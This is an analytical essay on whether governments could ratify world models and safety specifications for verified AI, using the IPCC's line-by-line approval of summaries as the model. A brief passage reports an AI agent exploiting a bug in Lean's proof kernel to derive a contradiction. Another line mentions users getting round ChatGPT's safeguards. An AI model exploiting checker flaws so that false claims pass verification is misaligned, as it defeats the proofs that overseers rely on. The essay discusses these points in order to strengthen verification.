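# Line-by-line government approval in the IPCC as a model for ratifying AI world models

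## What states would be asked to ratify

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Its authors are unpaid scientists who review the published literature and write an underlying report of thousands of pages, from which they draft a Summary for Policymakers (SPM) of a few dozen pages. Government delegations then go through the SPM line by line in a plenary session, with authors present, and settle each sentence by consensus, which means that nobody objects. The IPCC calls this approval, the most demanding of its three levels of endorsement.

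Some AI researchers hope that states will one day reassure each other about their AI systems by exchanging mathematical proofs of safety. Such a proof would rest on a description of how the world works and a statement of how much harm is acceptable. A government that rejects either would have no reason to accept the conclusion. Rival governments would therefore have to agree on a long technical text in some detail. The IPCC's approval procedure might be a useful model, since the IPCC is the best-known body whose members regularly do this. One obvious weakness of the analogy is that governments can make a sentence in an IPCC Summary for Policymakers vaguer without making it false, whereas changing a clause in a formal model may break every proof that depends on it.

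### The parts of a safety guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual form of this approach. The paper argues that testing can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none remains, noting that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. It proposes an alternative with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. In its strongest form, the verifier produces a proof certificate, a record that anyone can check again.

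Suppose that country A has built an AI system to dispatch electricity across its border with country B. Every five minutes the system decides how much each power station on either side should generate and how much power the cross-border lines should carry. The world model covers demand, weather, the physics of the grid, how often lines and stations fail, and what human operators do when an alarm goes off. The specification sets a ceiling: in any year, the probability that the dispatcher blacks out more than a million homes for over an hour must stay below 1 in 10,000. For a dispatcher π, a world model M and a blackout H, the verifier then tries to prove that

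P_M(H | π) < 1/10,000.

If A's engineers are unsure which of several models is right, they can give the verifier all of them, and the bound then has to hold in every one. Nobody has certified a dispatcher like this, but one Oxford team set out to write safety specifications for AI agents that would coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries across Britain's grid, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

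Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none. 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: a machine-learned generator of causal models. 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical law. 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
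| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: human judges. 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written, for limited properties. 4: logic with neural components for some concepts. 5: parts that AI writes and humans audit | 6: hand-written and comprehensive. 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none. 1–3: tests, from ad hoc to randomised | 4–7: automated search for failures, up to methods that would cover every input given unlimited time | 8: known coverage after a finite time. 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure. 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

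"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. It treats level 9 as enough for formal proofs because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long.

These scales rank safety, but delegates in a plenary would also need something to read. A black-box simulator may predict the grid well, but its assumptions are spread across many learned parameters, and a delegate cannot object to a single parameter. Level 3 seems to be the lowest level at which delegates could go through a world model line by line, as they do with an SPM. The levels can differ within one system, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, so a model for the dispatcher might rely on physical law for the transformers, audited statistics for storms and something looser for the operators. Governments would probably disagree mostly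 about the looser parts.

### Why a rival's certificate can be worth nothing

Country A sends B the dispatcher, the model, the specification and the certificate. B's engineers run the checker on their own machines, and it accepts the proof. This shows that the blackout probability stays under the ceiling if the world behaves as A's model describes, but the certificate contains no evidence on whether the model is accurate.

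Suppose that a blackout on this scale requires two cross-border lines to fail together, and that each fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. A's model treats the failures as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities and gives 1 in a million, far below the ceiling. But B's engineers have seen winter storms bring down both lines at once. In a model where storms cause most failures, the joint probability is close to 1 in 1,000, about ten times the ceiling. So the two governments can agree on every step of the proof and still disagree on whether the dispatcher is safe.

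The specification can cause the same trouble. A border province of B with 600,000 homes could lose power every winter without breaching a limit on blackouts of more than a million homes. B might also find 1 in 10,000 too high for a system that A's engineers control.

Even a good model weakens a guarantee somewhat, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven to comply over n steps will actually comply with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A dispatcher that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee for the year drops to about 90 per cent. To keep the model's share of the risk under the 1-in-10,000 ceiling, ε would have to be below about one in a billion. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every model error as a possible blackout. Still,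 two governments could easily have estimates of ε that differ by a factor of a thousand, and no proof would settle which was right.

Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that any proof of safety depends on four conditions it cannot itself establish. The verifier must accept only valid proofs, the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the formal description must match the running system. Specialists can work on the verifier and the theory without consulting governments. Kang and Kim call the adequacy of the definitions and of the description "questions of another kind", and these correspond roughly to the specification and the world model. Once a machine can check the proof, the remaining political work is to settle these two questions.

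Kang and Kim also require the prover to fix the formal system before choosing the statement, because anyone who picks the system afterwards can pick one in which the statement is provable. Rival states would face the same problem with a world model. If state A writes its model after building its dispatcher, it can leave out whatever counts against the dispatcher, perhaps without meaning to. That is a reason to agree on the model before exchanging proofs, as states would do under ratification.

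Dalrymple and colleagues expect certificates to help diplomacy. Parties with little trust in each other could confirm that a system meets specifications they can all audit, much as parties to nuclear treaties could check that others were not turning nuclear activities to military use. The comparison works only once the parties have agreed on the premises, because nuclear inspectors look for things a treaty already defines, while a party that can audit a specification can also reject it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme she directs, Ammann observes that a proof's value depends on the parties prepared to act on it. She adds that the recipient needs good reason to think the proof concerns the system in use, a problem that ratification would not solve.

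### What machines can already prove

Until recently, finding proofs took the most work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to Ammann's 2026 letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published by SoTA Letters. AI systems are changing this. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. A team also used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

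Mathematics has moved further. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that this is too much for any human to digest, so the kernel, a small section of Lean, checks each step against basic logical axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers.

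Each government could likewise commission its own checker, so none would have to trust a rival's software. This precaution is useful because checkers have bugs. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed several bugs in its kernel during 2026, and that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to derive a contradiction in two ways. A checker with a bug like that can accept a proof of any statement, even a false one.

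Machines are less help in checking that the statement proved is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about mathematics in Lean, contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A competent reader spots this at once, but larger statements are harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. Of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach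 to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, but a different one from the paper's.

All of this happened in pure mathematics, where experts agree on what the terms mean. There is no comparable agreement on when an AI dispatcher, rather than a storm or a tired operator, has caused a blackout.

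Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple launched it to show that advanced AI could run business-critical and safety-critical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. In late 2025 he cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose. He explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he now expected many of the required capabilities to arrive soon anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Existing projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended.

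There were good reasons for the change, chiefly the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending software against AI-assisted attack. But as a result, existing proofs mostly concern programs and theorems, including an operating-system core, helicopter flight-control software, a compression library and a great deal of mathematics. These proofs involve a small world model or none. The cross-border dispatcher needs a much larger one, and far fewer people are now working on world models.

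### Whether an adequate model can be written

Sceptics doubt that anyone can write such a world model, at least for general AI systems. A dispatcher acts on a power grid, which engineers have studied for a century, but a general assistant that writes software, advises officials and manages money acts on nearly everything, so its world model would have to include people, markets and other AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct, but lists them among its research priorities. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to a general AI system.

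They get around this by leaving human behaviour open. The model lists a set of possible human actions, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for each of them. The method is sound, but it is hard to decide what the set should include. If it includes an operator opening the wrong breaker at the worst moment, perhaps no dispatcher will pass. If it leaves that out, someone has decided that operators never do this, and B may disagree.

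In reply to the general objection, Dalrymple and colleagues say that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is right, but the guarantee may then be too weak for a government to act on, as the 90 per cent figure above would be. They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must have an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This seems less convincing, because a planner needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route. Kang and Kim's paper relies on the same asymmetry, since a single example proves that a program has an exploit but no finite list of passed tests proves that it has none. The delegates who would have to agree to an AI system's picture of the world may also be unable to read it.

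Finally, they note that the objection applies to every method of making AI safe. Any claim of safety rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model just writes them down. This is the reply that matters for ratification, because it does not require the model to be complete. B's engineers could object to the assumption that the line failures were independent only because A had stated it.

Formal proofs of safety also have a mathematical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough, so a missing certificate would not show that a rival state's system is dangerous. The theorem does not imply that any particular system lacks a proof, and Kang and Kim warn against the same misreading of Turing's result on undecidability. *Foundation World Models for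 Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a research programme in which an agent learns a predictive model and builds alongside it a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The supporting results so far cover parts of this, such as learned models with a measurable error. If the programme succeeded, a plenary would face the problem that the agent would keep revising the model after governments had agreed to it.

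On present evidence, the candidates for ratification are bounded systems. Besides power dispatch, the examples in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper include a data centre that must stay within legal caps on computing power and a DNA synthesiser that must reject dangerous sequences. Both would interest foreign governments. A ratified world model for a general-purpose AI system is much further off and may never be possible.

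### Existing proposals

There appears to be no published proposal for governments to ratify world models and safety specifications in a plenary, though some texts come close to parts of the idea. In their definition of a guaranteed safe system, Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification encodes society's risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation. They do not say who should deliberate, or how. Ammann wants diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications, and is interested in bargaining methods for combining their preferences. An older copy of the page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme includes a call for social scientists and lawyers to help make such systems governable through representative, collective decision-making.

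None of them assigns the task to governments, and they concentrate on how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would have domain experts audit the world model and would let regulators and the public challenge its assumptions, but they do not suggest that states should settle it by agreement. In the dispatch example, the quarrel over the storms was about the world model. Having a plenary of governments ratify that model would go beyond what any of these authors has proposed.

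The original programme aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. In her thesis, Ammann says she now considers a timely international consensus on this less likely, and she has moved the programme's effort towards making society more resilient.

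## How the IPCC approves a summary, step by step

Anyone designing a plenary for world models could start from the IPCC's written rules, but these cover only part of the procedure. They set out who drafts, who comments and in what order, and what a government commits to by endorsing a text. They contain very little about the plenary session itself, which delegates and authors run largely by custom. The best evidence on those customs comes from people who have attended.

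### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC (2013) sets out the rules in Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work, last amended that year. Besides approving a text line by line, governments can adopt it, which means endorsing it section by section. They can also accept it, which means agreeing, without discussing it line by line, that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject.

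Three Working Groups each write one volume of an IPCC assessment. The first covers physical science, the second impacts and adaptation, and the third cutting emissions. A shorter Synthesis Report then combines their findings. Each of the four reports has its own Summary for Policymakers (SPM), and the level of endorsement depends on the type of text.

| Text | Endorsement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
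| SPM of a Working Group volume | Approval | The Working Group; the Panel then accepts it |
| Underlying report of that volume | Acceptance | The Working Group |
| SPM of the Synthesis Report | Approval | The Panel |
| Longer text of the Synthesis Report (30 to 50 pages) | Adoption | The Panel |
| Methodology report on greenhouse gas inventories | Adoption for the overview chapter, acceptance for the rest | The Panel |
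| Technical papers | None | The Bureau, the IPCC's elected scientific leadership, acts as an editorial board |

The Panel, the plenary of all member governments, cannot change an SPM that a Working Group has approved, because every government was free to take part in the Working Group's session. An underlying report must carry a cover notice that the Working Group has accepted it "but not approved in detail". According to Appendix A, the volume and technical detail of the chapters limit how far a session can change them.

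Governments therefore examine the summary closely and largely trust the chapters. A world model and its specification, written out in full, would probably be closer to the chapters in length and difficulty. But a proof can depend on any clause in the model or specification, so acceptance alone might not reassure a rival state.

The IPCC does not appear to have amended Appendix A since 2013. An IPCC fact sheet on approval, revised in January 2024, still refers readers to that text. The Panel had planned a review of its Principles, but in 2021 it took the item off the agenda and deferred it to an in-person session, according to the IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026). According to an addendum to that paper, delegations had no objection in principle to a task group on the review, but they disagreed about its timing and whether it should work between sessions.

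### From outline to final draft

Governments take their first decisions years before the approval session. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate experts, who draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The Panel then decides whether to produce the report and agrees on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The outline is only a list of chapter titles with indicative bullet points, but delegates study its wording carefully. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) reports that some have opposed any mention of "fossil fuel" because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. Others have opposed references to the national pledges under the Paris Agreement while countries were still disputing them in the climate negotiations.

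Governments and observer organisations also nominate possible authors, but the Bureau of each Working Group selects them, aiming for a range of scientific views, regions and experience and for a balance of men and women. Each team should include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. Lead authors must set out competing views that have significant scientific support, and the arguments for them. This last duty would be important for world models. If A's engineers think line failures are independent and B's think storms cause them, an IPCC-style author team would have to describe both positions in the underlying report, and delegates could not later claim that the alternative was new to them.

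The authors then write on their own and send out drafts. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second for at least eight weeks, alongside the first draft of the SPM, and each government sends a single set of comments. Authors have to consider every comment and record what they did about it. The philosopher John Broome, an author of Working Group III's 2014 report on cutting emissions, writes in *At the IPCC* that the volume received 38,000 comments, of which he handled about 600 himself. The IPCC keeps drafts confidential until governments have accepted the report, then publishes them with the comments and the replies.

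Governments can comment in writing once more, on the final draft of the SPM, shortly before the session. The IPCC (2011) added this round to its rules to reflect what Working Groups already did. The round lets delegates arrive with prepared positions and warns authors of most objections. But some governments hold back objections, and many never comment because they lack time, money or expertise.

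About fifty people, mostly the authors who coordinate the chapters, write the SPM under the direction of the Working Group's co-chairs. The fullest account of their work is *Inside the IPCC* (2024), by O'Reilly, Vardy and two other social scientists, who attended twelve authors' meetings during the Sixth Assessment and conducted more than 200 interviews. They found that authors commonly censor themselves at this stage. The team goes through the governments' comments, which may ask for both a longer and a shorter report, and judges which statements can get through the plenary. It often drops statements that drew hostile comments, though it may defend one. It also prepares alternative wordings in reserve.

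Working Group III, for instance, had prepared a figure on how feasible various ways of cutting emissions are. Governments had sent hostile comments, the literature was fairly new to the IPCC, no earlier SPM contained such a figure, and the co-chairs did not feel strongly about it. The team removed it before the 2022 session and put the message in words, leaving the figure in the longer Technical Summary. Nobody in the plenary had to object, so a record of the session would understate how much governments influenced the text. Such caution did not make the session easier for the authors, and one of them told O'Reilly and colleagues that trying to guess what countries wanted had been unnecessary and had not worked.

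### In the room

A session normally runs from Monday to Friday in a conference centre. Delegates sit in alphabetical order of country, facing the authors and Bureau members on a podium. A large screen shows the SPM, and staff enter amendments as tracked changes. Delegates may comment on any sentence, footnote, figure or table.

The colour of each sentence on the screen shows its status, as O'Reilly and colleagues describe:

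- Yellow marks a sentence that the plenary is discussing.
- Purple marks a sentence that the chair has "parked", which means put off until later.
- Cyan marks wording that comes from outside the plenary, usually from a smaller meeting.
- Green marks an approved sentence.

The chair opens a sentence for discussion, delegates comment, and the authors reply. When nobody else asks to speak, the chair brings down the gavel and the sentence turns green. Silence counts as consent. Delegates who stay silent accept the sentence as the group's position on behalf of their governments, without declaring that it is true or well put.

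Delegates cannot introduce findings that the underlying report does not assess, so they argue about how the SPM represents that report. De Pryck and Hulme list the usual grounds, which include clarity, scientific accuracy, balance, relevance to policy, and the need to avoid prescribing policy. The March 2023 session in Interlaken, Switzerland, which approved the SPM of the latest Synthesis Report, offers many examples. The main record is *58th Session of the IPCC* (2023), published by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that observes IPCC plenaries. India wanted to delete a sentence saying that carbon dioxide concentrations were higher in 2019 than at any time in at least 2 million years, arguing that it gave policymakers nothing to act on. More than a dozen countries objected, many of them because they thought the sentence conveyed how serious the situation was, and the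 Panel approved it unchanged. China wanted the SPM to mention that emissions had grown more slowly after 2010 than in the previous decade. The authors drafted a sentence with both growth rates, and the Panel approved it.

If delegates disagree on a passage, it goes to a contact group or a huddle. A contact group is a formal meeting in a separate room, which can continue over several days. Two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country, co-chair it and must stay neutral and look for agreement. A huddle is an informal conversation at the back of the hall or in a corridor, which the chair or the delegates arrange on the spot. The result returns to the plenary for approval. In 2011 a task group discussed whether to require chairs to set up contact groups promptly, and concluded that this was a matter of good chairing rather than rules.

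Much of the negotiation seems to happen in smaller meetings. In the Bulletin's account of 2023, the plenary repeatedly sent paragraphs to contact groups and approved them without further comment when they came back. Only large delegations can send someone to each meeting. O'Reilly and colleagues estimate that only about forty governments took an active part in the approval sessions of the Sixth Assessment. The others mostly consented to text that those governments had negotiated.

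### One sentence at Interlaken

Paragraph A.4.2 of the 2023 summary covered the cost of various ways to cut emissions. Hoesung Lee, the chair, first took comments on all of section A.4 so that the authors could consider them before a contact group discussed the text. Denmark, supported by the United Kingdom, Luxembourg and Sweden, wanted the paragraph to specify how far the costs of solar power, wind power and lithium-ion batteries had fallen. The Bahamas asked the authors to make clear that the trend did not extend to options such as carbon capture and storage. Saudi Arabia wanted more emphasis on technologies that remove carbon dioxide, and on others that it considered unavoidable.

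The contact group met on Saturday, a day after the session was due to end. That evening Denmark asked the plenary to add a sentence stating that electricity from solar panels and wind "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Norway and Germany supported the request, and Germany called the sentence paramount. Finland said that fossil fuel use was the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed the sentence.

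The authors then proposed their own sentence, which stated that maintaining emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than moving to low-emission ones. India and Brazil complained that this favoured developed countries because it left out feasibility and the difficulties of the change. Finland and Denmark insisted that the summary convey how cheap and widely available solar and wind power had become. Neither side maintained its objection, and the Panel approved the sentence and the paragraph.

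Denmark's sentence named two technologies and the fuels they undercut, and it stated a present fact. The approved sentence names no energy source and says only that one course may cost more than another in some places. Both fit the evidence, and an energy economist could work out much of the first from the second, but a minister who read only the summary probably could not. According to the IPCC's fact sheet, approval is meant to make statements "as direct, clear and unambiguous as possible", but here it produced the less direct of two available sentences. Still, Denmark was asking for an addition, so Saudi Arabia kept a sentence out of the draft rather than removing one.

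Press reports simplified the episode. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* repeated a journalist's summary in which Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause and Saudi Arabia kept the line out. In the Bulletin's account, Finland's remark supported Denmark's position, and Saudi Arabia was opposing a comparison of costs. Denmark had more success with another paragraph, on energy systems with net-zero emissions. Backed by eight other countries, it asked for wording on the affordability and availability of renewable energy from Working Group III's volume. South Africa and Saudi Arabia objected, but the authors agreed, and the approved paragraph mentions solar and wind power's large contribution to cutting emissions. The Bulletin covers only the plenary, so what the contact group said about A.4.2 on Saturday remains private.

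### When agreement fails

Principle 10 of the Principles Governing IPCC Work commits members to use their "best endeavours to reach consensus". If they can't agree, the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization govern procedural questions. For reports, the meeting explains the differing views and, if a government asks, records them. Scientific differences go in the document itself, and differences over policy or procedure go in the report of the session. IPCC chair Skea (2025) presented Principle 10 in slides under the heading "consensus may not always be possible".

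Under the rules, a single government cannot block a summary, because the others can approve a sentence over its objection and print the objection in a footnote. In practice, they almost always bargain instead. Governments dislike having their names attached to a dissent, and IPCC participants see such a footnote as a public sign that consensus has broken down. Both sides therefore have reason to avoid using the rule, and it serves mainly as a threat.

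A 2022 dispute shows how the threat works. Working Group II's summary had a section on what would happen if warming passed 1.5°C for some decades and then fell back. China argued that there were too few data on such an overshoot and wanted the text not to single out 1.5°C. O'Reilly and colleagues describe four days of talks in a contact group led by Switzerland and Ghana, after which the matter returned to the plenary and China eventually stood alone. Someone suggested recording its view in a footnote, and delegates then disagreed about whether to name China in it. They settled on caveats instead. One sentence now begins with a statement that model-based assessments of overshoot are limited. A footnote explains why the authors have high confidence in another sentence despite limited evidence, and an "e.g." stands before one mention of 1.5°C. China could not weaken the section's headline statement,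 which still refers to 1.5°C.

Governments value words in the text more than an entry in the minutes. At Interlaken, Brazil objected to a paragraph on transport because it covered electric vehicles without recognising countries where biofuels are the most practical alternative. The chair asked delegates to approve the paragraph anyway and offered to record Brazil's comment in the minutes. Brazil called this insufficient. The authors then added a sentence on sustainable biofuels from an earlier summary, and delegates approved the paragraph.

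Delegates can also agree to delete the passage. The draft of Working Group III's 2022 summary included a figure comparing actual and needed investment in cutting emissions, divided into developed and developing countries. The United States rejected that division, and China, which the figure counted as developing, insisted on it. The authors offered a version without the labels, but China refused it. The co-chair removed the figure and said the IPCC was losing it potentially because of four words. It reappeared a year later in the longer text of the Synthesis Report, where the United States allowed it but recorded its opposition.

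The words "developed" and "developing" stayed in the text of the 2022 summary. The United States could accept them there because no sentence listed which countries belonged to which group. Adding up the investment for the figure, however, required assigning every country to one group or the other. A formal world model would also require such assignments, because a verifier cannot compute with a category whose members the parties have left open.

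If a whole document fails, governments can fall back on text they have already approved. In 1990 the IPCC's first chair, Bert Bolin, wrote a synthesis of the three volumes, but the plenary did not approve it. *Politics of Approval* reports that delegates reached agreement by combining long extracts from Working Group I's summary with some of the less contentious conclusions of the other two. Authors today also rely on earlier approvals to defend single sentences. At Interlaken they often answered a proposed amendment by pointing out that governments had approved the sentence in an earlier summary.

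### Holding the pen

IPCC participants like to say that the authors "hold the pen", but the written rule is weaker. Under Appendix A, the session should consult the coordinating lead authors so that the SPM is fully consistent with the main report. The appendix gives them no veto, though by custom they have something close to one. De Pryck and Hulme judge that the IPCC could not normally accept a change without the authors' consent unless prepared to face severe criticism.

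The authors used this power many times at Interlaken. Iran wanted to mention natural causes of warming, and an author objected because natural causes had made a minimal contribution. When Ecuador questioned the label "high confidence" on one statement, the chair reminded the Panel that such labels were the authors' responsibility. Mexico asked the authors to write "Latin America" instead of "Central and South America" in a list of especially vulnerable regions. They declined because the literature did not support the change, and the dispute ended with a footnote explaining which part of Mexico the regional term covers.

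In all of these cases the authors were defending the accuracy of a statement. They have much less authority over emphasis and omission. A long report supports many different summaries, and a vague sentence usually passes a consistency test more easily than a precise one. The approved sentence in A.4.2, which the authors wrote themselves, passed the test. O'Reilly and colleagues add that the test is harder to apply to findings from the social sciences, where context matters more.

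They also found that governments pressed authors to give way. Authors had to propose new wording on the spot while keeping up with the underlying report, several versions of the SPM and a stream of messages from colleagues. "At 4 am you just say yes," one of them said. Another thought the authors had conceded too much on one or two points where the evidence was good enough to stand firm. A coordinating lead author believed some governments delayed the text on purpose, expecting everyone else to become desperate to finish. Tiredness also made people lose track of why the text had changed. On the last day at Interlaken, China asked why "developing countries" had become "developing regions" in a paragraph on finance. An author replied that nobody could remember, and they changed it back.

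The authors do have one strong form of leverage that the rules do not mention, which is the threat to resign. De Pryck and Hulme recount that during the approval of the 2014 Synthesis Report, governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, and the authors threatened to resign. According to Broome, who took part, this "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", since they did not want the authors to leave. Mediators went between the two sides the next day, and the paragraph survived.

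At Working Group III's session earlier that year, by contrast, the delegates formed a huddle late one evening to settle a text among themselves while the authors "were left as spectators", in Broome's words, according to an extract in Daily Nous' *Service to the Planet, Sentence-by-Sentence*. On the last night, Saudi Arabia secured the deletion of every reference in the SPM to parts of the report that grouped countries by income. An author quoted in Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* thought that a joint threat to withdraw their names might have had an effect, but nobody had organised one. It was 4:30 in the morning, and the authors were scattered around the room, some of them half asleep.

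The threat probably works because a summary disowned by its scientists would be of little use even to the governments that got their way. But it works only if the authors are united, awake and willing to risk years of unpaid work, and it would lose its force if they used it often. One success and one missed opportunity are too little evidence to judge how reliable it is. A state that wanted protection against a bad amendment to a world model would have little reason to depend on it.

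### Changing the chapters afterwards

After governments approve an SPM, the authors may still have to edit the underlying report. Appendix A allows only minor editorial corrections to an accepted report and changes needed to make it consistent with the SPM. The lead authors list the consistency changes in writing, and the Panel receives the list when it considers the SPM for acceptance.

The session must keep the SPM consistent with the findings in the chapters, and the authors afterwards bring the chapters into line with the SPM. Only the authors may make these edits, they must disclose them, and they may make no other change of substance. The rule is therefore narrower than a permission for diplomats to rewrite the science, though a critic could read it that way. If the authors have done their job in the session, the SPM contains nothing that the chapters contradict, and the edits should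 be small. This protection depends on the authors' judgment, which they may have to exercise at four in the morning.

For the Synthesis Report, the Panel first approves the SPM provisionally, line by line. It then goes through the longer text section by section and notes where the authors need to alter it to match the SPM or the Working Group reports. At Interlaken, delegates spent most of the week on the much shorter summary. They began the second stage at 4:20 on Sunday afternoon, and the chair closed the meeting at 7:35 that evening.

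Even in those three hours delegates disagreed about what consistency required. Saudi Arabia asked the authors to delete a sentence from the longer text because it was no longer in the SPM. Andreas Fischlin, a vice-chair of Working Group II, asked whether anything deleted from one text should always be deleted from the other. France thought it depended on whether delegates had failed to agree on the sentence or had merely found it unsuitable for a summary. Switzerland replied that the SPM had to rest on the longer text but not the other way round. An author explained that the sentence had been cut from the SPM only to save space. Germany wanted the longer text to include the phrase "deep, rapid and sustained", which delegates had added to the SPM.

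In a prose report, such a change alters a sentence and perhaps its neighbours. If a plenary copied the rule for the cross-border dispatcher, engineers would have to adjust the world model to match a summary that diplomats had just negotiated. If the summary described simultaneous line failures as "rare", someone would have to decide whether that meant one in a million or one in a thousand, and the proof would hold for only one of those numbers.

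## What approval does to the text

People who have taken part in approval sessions disagree about what the sessions do to a summary. John Houghton, who led Working Group I in its early years, claimed in 2007 that no SPM had ever changed for political or ideological reasons. Kari De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that social scientists have increasingly challenged this view. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who coordinated a chapter of the 2014 report on cutting emissions, complained that governments had insisted on detailed changes for purely political reasons. Until about ten years ago, the evidence on both sides was mainly memoirs, blog posts and press reports. Comparing drafts with final texts is a better test, though it can't settle everything.

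### The growth of eight summaries

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the final text of all eight SPMs from the fourth (2007) and fifth (2013–14) assessments with the drafts that governments had received for written comment. All eight grew, by between 17 and 53 per cent, excluding words in figures and tables. The average SPM went from 5,572 words to 7,270 in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth.

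Politically sensitive passages often grew more than the rest. In Working Group I's 2013 summary, the findings on observed warming grew from 132 words to 217, and those on the "hiatus", an apparent slowdown in warming that newspapers had discussed before the session, grew from 54 to 128. Working Group II's findings on global economic impacts grew from 113 to 259 after the press reported them from a leaked draft. Delegates who disagree about a claim can usually reach agreement by adding the figure, condition or example that each side wants, and they seem to cut text only when this fails.

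Approval sometimes fails. Article 2 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which countries negotiate over emissions, sets the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. Working Group II's 2014 summary had a box of findings relevant to Article 2. Delegates discussed the box at length, expanded it from 445 words to 593, and approved it. Seven months later, a 156-word box on the same subject was dropped at the session on the Synthesis Report. Mach and colleagues think such differences depend partly on how chairs manage the sessions.

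Readability changed in both directions. On a standard score based on word and sentence length, four of the eight SPMs became easier to read. Most became more cohesive, meaning they connected their ideas more explicitly. Seven of the eight still used more abstract wording than comparable World Bank and US government summaries, which scientists had worked on with professional editors.

### One summary, revision by revision

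Mach and colleagues also classified every change to a single SPM, the one on impacts and adaptation that Working Group II approved in March 2014. They counted 886 revisions, treating two edits to one sentence as separate if they had different purposes. The authors had made 598 of them before the session, mostly in answer to governments' written comments, and the other 288 came in the plenary. Each revision received up to two purposes from a list of eleven. The main ones were these:

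| Purpose | Share before the session | Share in the plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Fuller range of examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |

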